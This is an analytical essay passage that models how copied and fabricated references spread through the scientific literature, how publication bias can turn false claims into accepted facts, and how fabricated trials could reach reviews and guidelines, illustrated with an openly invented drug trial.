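Simkin and Roychowdhury also reached a similar result without misprints. In another model, an author picks five papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with a probability of 14%. With these settings, the model reproduces how unevenly some 18,500 physics papers were cited, including the 44 with at least 500 citations. Authors in the model copy each reference 5 × 0.14 = 0.7 times on average, so about 70% of all references are copies. Simkin and Roychowdhury chose both settings to fit the data, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

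### Copying a reference does not prove that the author never read the paper

A repeated misprint shows where an author got the page number but not whether the author read the paper, because people often read a paper and later paste in the reference from whatever source is convenient. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they cannot rigorously prove that people who copy a citation haven't read the paper, but they consider this the simplest explanation.

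That assumption is harder to defend today. In Xu and colleagues' survey of mostly computing researchers, 72.6% said they usually get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, 17.9% export them from publishers and only 4.8% copy them from other papers. Google Scholar did not exist in 2002. An error in its records could now appear in many papers even if their authors had all read the cited work and never seen one another's reference lists.

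*sciwrite-lint* (2026), a later paper on manuscript-checking software, already omits the caveat and gives the result as 70–90% of citations copied "without reading the original". It also calls the wrong title for the AugMix paper a fabricated citation, although the paper is real. Greenberg saw claims about β-amyloid gain certainty in the same way.

Other objections change the estimate less. Two authors could make the same misprint by chance, but there are more than 50 likely ways to misprint a typical reference. If all were equally likely, each would account for about four of the 196 misprinted citations, not 78. Some authors repeated their own misprints in later papers, and allowing for these repeats raises the share of authors who used the original from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 supposedly misprinted citations in the articles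 themselves and found that 16 were correct.

The choice of famous papers matters more. Authors are likely to find a famous paper in someone else's reference list, but more often come across a little-known paper directly. If 20% of authors who find a paper through a reference list then consult it, the model implies that about four of the ten authors citing a paper with ten citations used the original. For papers in the journal *Physical Review D*, the average share is about a third.

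### How many copies could a fabricated reference leave?

If 77 of every 100 references are copies, then authors have directly copied each reference 0.77 times on average. Call this number m. Other authors copy the copies, so the total number of descendants is

m + m² + m³ + … = m / (1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. At m = 0.77 this gives 3.3, which matches the 3.4 above apart from rounding.

Suppose, for illustration, that authors copied fabricated references as readily as they copied references to the 1973 physics paper. One hundred fabricated references would then lead to about 335 more. If journal checks stopped half of the copies, m would fall to 0.385 and the hundred would lead to only about 63 more. The total falls by more than four fifths because a copy stopped before publication can't be copied by later authors.

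Individual references would also differ widely from the average. If the number of direct copies varied randomly around 0.77, following a Poisson distribution, 46% of the fabricated references would have no copies, while a few would end up in dozens of papers. Misprints show the same pattern, with most appearing once and a few appearing dozens of times.

An author who looks up a misprinted reference will usually find the paper and cite it correctly. Looking up a fabricated one, such as the invented velotrine trial by Hartmann, Osei and Lindqvist, turns up nothing, so the author should leave it out. A fabricated reference can therefore spread only through people who don't look it up, or through a chatbot, template or database that gives the same entry to several authors.

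### Why nobody knows the copying rate for fabricated references

The closest thing to a measurement is Xu and colleagues' audit of eight AI and security conferences. In their table, 604 papers contained 738 invalid references, which they could not trace or which had a seriously wrong title. Of the ten they list as appearing in the most papers, the top three were in 16, seven and five papers, the next six were in three each, and the last was in two.

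These ten errors account for 48 of the 738 references, so 38 were repeats. The last error on the list appeared in two papers, so no error outside the list can have appeared in more than two. If each of those errors appeared only once, the 38 repeats are the only ones and m is about 0.05. If each appeared twice, m is about 0.52. The lower figure is probably closer, since Xu and colleagues would have had good reason to mention hundreds of repeated pairs.

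| Direct copies per reference (m) | Basis | Descendants of 100 references | If checks stop half of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Conference audit, lowest estimate | 5 | 3 |
| 0.52 | Conference audit, highest estimate | 108 | 35 |
| 0.77 | Misprints in citations of the 1973 physics paper | 335 | 63 |

Even the range from 0.05 to 0.52 is uncertain. It probably overstates copying between papers, because the 16 papers with the wrong AugMix title seem to have got it from a conference website. It could also understate copying, because the audit would have missed copies published outside its eight conferences, and references first printed in 2025 had hardly any time to spread before it ended. Many of the errors also predate chatbots, so the range describes bad references in general rather than fabricated ones.

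The larger audits can't provide a better number, because the fake references that are copied most can pass their checks as real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, set the threshold for counting a reference as real at three mentions or citations in Google Scholar. They found a similar rise over time with a threshold of two citations, but the lower threshold excludes even more of the copied references.

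The value of m is probably lower for fabricated references than for famous papers. Language models usually invent a different reference each time, so few start out in more than one paper. In the model with five randomly chosen papers, a reference gets copied only if later authors pick the paper that contains it. Many fabricated references are in papers by people who had published little, and these papers may attract few readers. Those readers will usually copy the real references rather than the false one. Automated checks at journals and conferences should lower m further.

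However, the copying rate may not stay constant. Once a few papers have cited a fabricated reference, Google Scholar may create an entry for it with a "Cite" button. An author who uses that button gets a formatted reference from a source that most researchers in the survey rely on. Of the 75 AI users who answered a related question, 13 (17.3%) said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them. m could therefore be very low for the first few copies and much higher after that, which a single average would not show.

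The formula also can't show that the spread will stop. In any set of references, copies are only part of the total, so the average number of copies per reference is always below 1. This is true even for a fabricated reference whose citations double every year, because the newest citations have not yet had time to be copied. To learn whether citations of a fabricated reference are declining, researchers would have to follow individual entries for several years. They could start with fabricated references from 2023 and search later reference lists for the same titles, leaving out papers by the same authors and entries supplied by a shared template or database.

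### What a growing literature changes

Copied references have more places to go when scientists publish more papers each year. Simkin and Roychowdhury include this in a year-by-year model. A share α of references goes to papers from the previous year, and authors copy the rest from the reference lists of those papers. They estimate α at about 10% and the yearly growth in the number of citations, β, at about 5%. Each citation this year then leads to an average of λ copies next year:

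λ = (1 − α)(1 + β) = 0.9 × 1.05 ≈ 0.945

Without growth, λ would be 0.9. One citation leads to an expected total of λ / (1 − λ) later ones, which is nine at 0.9 and about 17 at 0.945, so a small difference in λ nearly doubles the total. With growth just above 11% a year, λ would pass 1 and the expected total would have no limit.

These values describe references in general, nearly all of which are real. If the literature grew by 5% between one round of copying and the next, 100 fabricated references would have about 422 descendants instead of 335 at m = 0.77, but the number would barely change at m = 0.05. So if AI helps researchers publish many more papers, that growth will matter most for false references that are already copied often.

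The number of copies can also grow without making a reader more likely to come across one. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that even a paper whose citations increase every year gains them more slowly than the literature grows, so its share of all citations shrinks.

In a more realistic version of the model, papers differ in how likely an author is to cite them after considering them. This version closely matches the citations of physics papers published in 1975. If authors' willingness to cite is spread evenly from lowest to highest, about 5% of papers have a λ above 1, and about one paper in 400 would go on being cited forever. Simkin and Roychowdhury aren't sure such papers exist outside the model, but the model suggests that an average m could be misleading for fabricated references too. A fabricated title that states exactly what hundreds of authors in a busy field want to cite could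 spread far more than one about an obscure detail.

A bad input can also make a simple model look alarming. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), İlter assumes that each generation of papers inherits its references at random from the last, that a fixed share becomes unverifiable each time, and that nobody corrects a reference. At İlter's rate of 17%, half of all references would be unverifiable after about 3.7 generations. But most of that 17% were false alarms. Only 0.9% of references resembled nothing in the databases, and at that rate it would take about 77 generations.

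### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Counting references does not show whether anyone believes the claims they support. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) models researchers testing a claim repeatedly until their community believes it strongly enough to treat it as a fact or doubts it enough to reject it.

Some tests give the wrong answer. If the claim is false, a test supports it anyway with probability α, the false-positive rate. If the claim is true, a test fails to support it with probability β, the false-negative rate. (These symbols have nothing to do with the α and β of the citation model.) Researchers publish every positive result but only a share ρ of the negative ones. The share of published results that are positive is therefore

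for a true claim: ωT = (1 − β) / ((1 − β) + βρ)

for a false claim: ωF = α / (α + (1 − α)ρ)

Readers see only the published results and don't allow for the missing ones. They update their belief with Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a claim is true. Each positive result multiplies the odds by (1 − β)/α, and each negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). Nissen and colleagues take logarithms, which turns the multiplications into steps up and down:

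step after a positive result: d₁ = ln((1 − β) / α)

step after a negative result: d₀ = ln(β / (1 − α))

For a false claim, the average step per published study is

ωF × d₁ + (1 − ωF) × d₀

In one of their examples, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, so a positive result triples the odds and a negative result halves them. Out of 100 tests of a false claim, 20 are positive and 80 are negative. If researchers publish all of them, the average step is −0.33, so the odds fall by about 28% with each study and readers gradually reject the claim. If researchers publish only a tenth of the negative results, readers see 20 positive and 8 negative studies. The average step is then +0.59, and the odds rise by about 80% with each published study. At that rate, a false claim that readers first gave a 10% chance of being true would reach 90% after seven or eight studies. Belief in the false claim rises on average whenever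 researchers publish less than about 40% of the negative results.

Researchers could plausibly publish only a tenth of their negative results. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials, but only three of the 24 negative trials as negative. They had published another five negative trials in a way that made them look positive.

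In the model, true claims almost always become accepted, so the main danger is accepting false ones. Asking for more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help if each published study raises belief in a false claim on average, because more studies then make its acceptance more certain. False claims are also more likely to be accepted when readers underestimate error rates. When β is 0.2 and readers assume a false-positive rate of 5% but the true rate is 25%, false claims can become accepted even if researchers publish every result.

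In the model, readers weigh every published result, which is probably too optimistic. Real readers can overlook published contrary findings, as most did with β-amyloid.

It is too pessimistic in other ways. Researchers often lose interest in a claim before they settle it. A negative result also becomes more surprising, and easier to publish, once most people believe the claim. When Nissen and colleagues let ρ rise with belief, false claims became accepted much less often. A false fact can also conflict with true ones, which gives researchers a reason to test it again.

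### Adding fabricated papers to the model

Nissen and colleagues did not include fabricated studies, but their formulas can easily be extended. Suppose that for every genuine published study of a false claim, someone adds f fabricated papers that all support it. The positive share becomes

(ωF + f) / (1 + f)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, belief in the false claim rises on average when more than 38.7% of published results are positive. If researchers publish every genuine result, ωF is 0.2, and f must reach about 0.3 for belief to rise on average.

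If ten genuine studies test the claim that velotrine prevents migraine, and the drug is useless, two come out positive and eight negative. Each positive result triples a reader's odds that the claim is true and each negative result halves them, so the odds change by a factor of 3² / 2⁸, or about 1/28. Adding three fabricated trials in favour of the drug changes the factor to 3⁵ / 2⁸, or 0.95, which leaves the odds almost where they started despite the ten genuine studies. With a fourth fabricated trial, the odds rise to nearly three times their starting value.

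The result depends mainly on how many negative results researchers publish. If they publish half, about 0.09 fabricated papers per genuine one, or one for every 11, are enough to raise belief in the false claim. If they publish fewer than 40%, belief rises without any fabrication. More accurate tests also help, but less. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, a false-negative rate of 0.2 and full publication, raising belief takes about 0.48 fabricated papers per genuine one.

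With 0.3 fabricated papers per genuine one, 23% of published studies would be fabricated. That is well above the 7% to 10% of cancer papers that may come from paper mills, based on screening by Scancar and colleagues. With 0.09 per genuine paper, the share would be 8%, within that range. But the share for any one claim can differ greatly from the field's average. Mills spread their papers over many genes and cancers, so most claims will have few fabricated papers or none. On a narrow question, the share can be much higher. For droperidol and granisetron, for example, journals later retracted 16 of the 19 trials.

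This extension assumes that every fabricated paper supports the same claim and that readers trust fabricated papers as much as genuine ones. Chatbot errors in different directions would partly cancel out. Papers from a company that wanted to sell velotrine, or from a mill that copied whatever result was fashionable, would fit the first assumption better. Readers who suspected fabrication would give every positive study less weight, including the genuine ones.

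### An estimate for 100 undetected fabricated trials

An estimate for fabricated trials should start from what happened to earlier unreliable trials. Xu and colleagues' VITALITY study of retracted trials provides the best available rates. The table shows the study's totals scaled down to 100 trials.

| Stage | Count for 1,330 retracted trials | Per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials pooled in at least one review | 312 | 23 |
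| Reviews that pooled a retracted trial | 847 | 64 |
| Reviews with a badly distorted result | 68 | 5 |
| Guideline documents that drew on those reviews | 157 | 12 |

If 100 fabricated trials spread like these retracted ones, 23 would enter reviews, 64 reviews would contain at least one, and 12 guideline documents would draw on a distorted review. About ten of the 12 would come from global, regional or national academic associations, as 86% of the 157 documents did. Using only Cochrane reviews would not avoid the problem, since 19 of the 68 distorted reviews were Cochrane's. Panels don't always rely on the distorted result, so the estimate does not mean that 12 recommendations would be wrong.

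Retracted trials may be a poor guide to undetected ones, because widely read trials are more likely both to attract critics and to enter reviews. That would make these rates too high for obscure trials. The trials by the six most prolific authors, which journals typically took 14 years to retract, also push the rates up. About a third of the trials date from 2010 or earlier, so they had far longer to enter reviews than a trial fabricated this year.

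Retraction, by contrast, lowers the rates, because reviewers who check for retractions leave the trial out. New reviews can keep including an undetected trial for as long as people study the treatment. Nobody knows how many more reviews would have used the VITALITY trials if journals had never retracted them.

The share of trials that enter any review has the largest effect on the estimate of affected reviews. If that share were under 4%, as it was for Tang and Cai's paper-mill articles, rather than 23%, and the other rates stayed the same, 100 fabricated trials would affect about ten reviews and two guideline documents. VITALITY is the better comparison for most clinical trials, but a hastily generated trial in a journal that few reviewers search might be included about as rarely as a mill article.

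The estimate for guidelines depends just as much on the definition of a distorted review. Xu and colleagues searched for guidelines that used a review only if removing the retracted trials had changed both the direction and the significance of a result, or had reversed a result that stayed significant. Only 8% of the reviews met this standard. If a looser standard doubled that share and guideline panels used the additional reviews as often as the others, the estimate would rise from 12 documents to 24.

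The number of fabricated trials is the largest unknown. If the trials concerned unrelated treatments, 1,000 of them would affect about ten times as many reviews and guidelines as 100 would. If many concerned the same treatment, they would affect fewer reviews but distort each one more. One meta-analysis in VITALITY contained 37 retracted trials, and removing a single false trial from among that many would hardly change the result.
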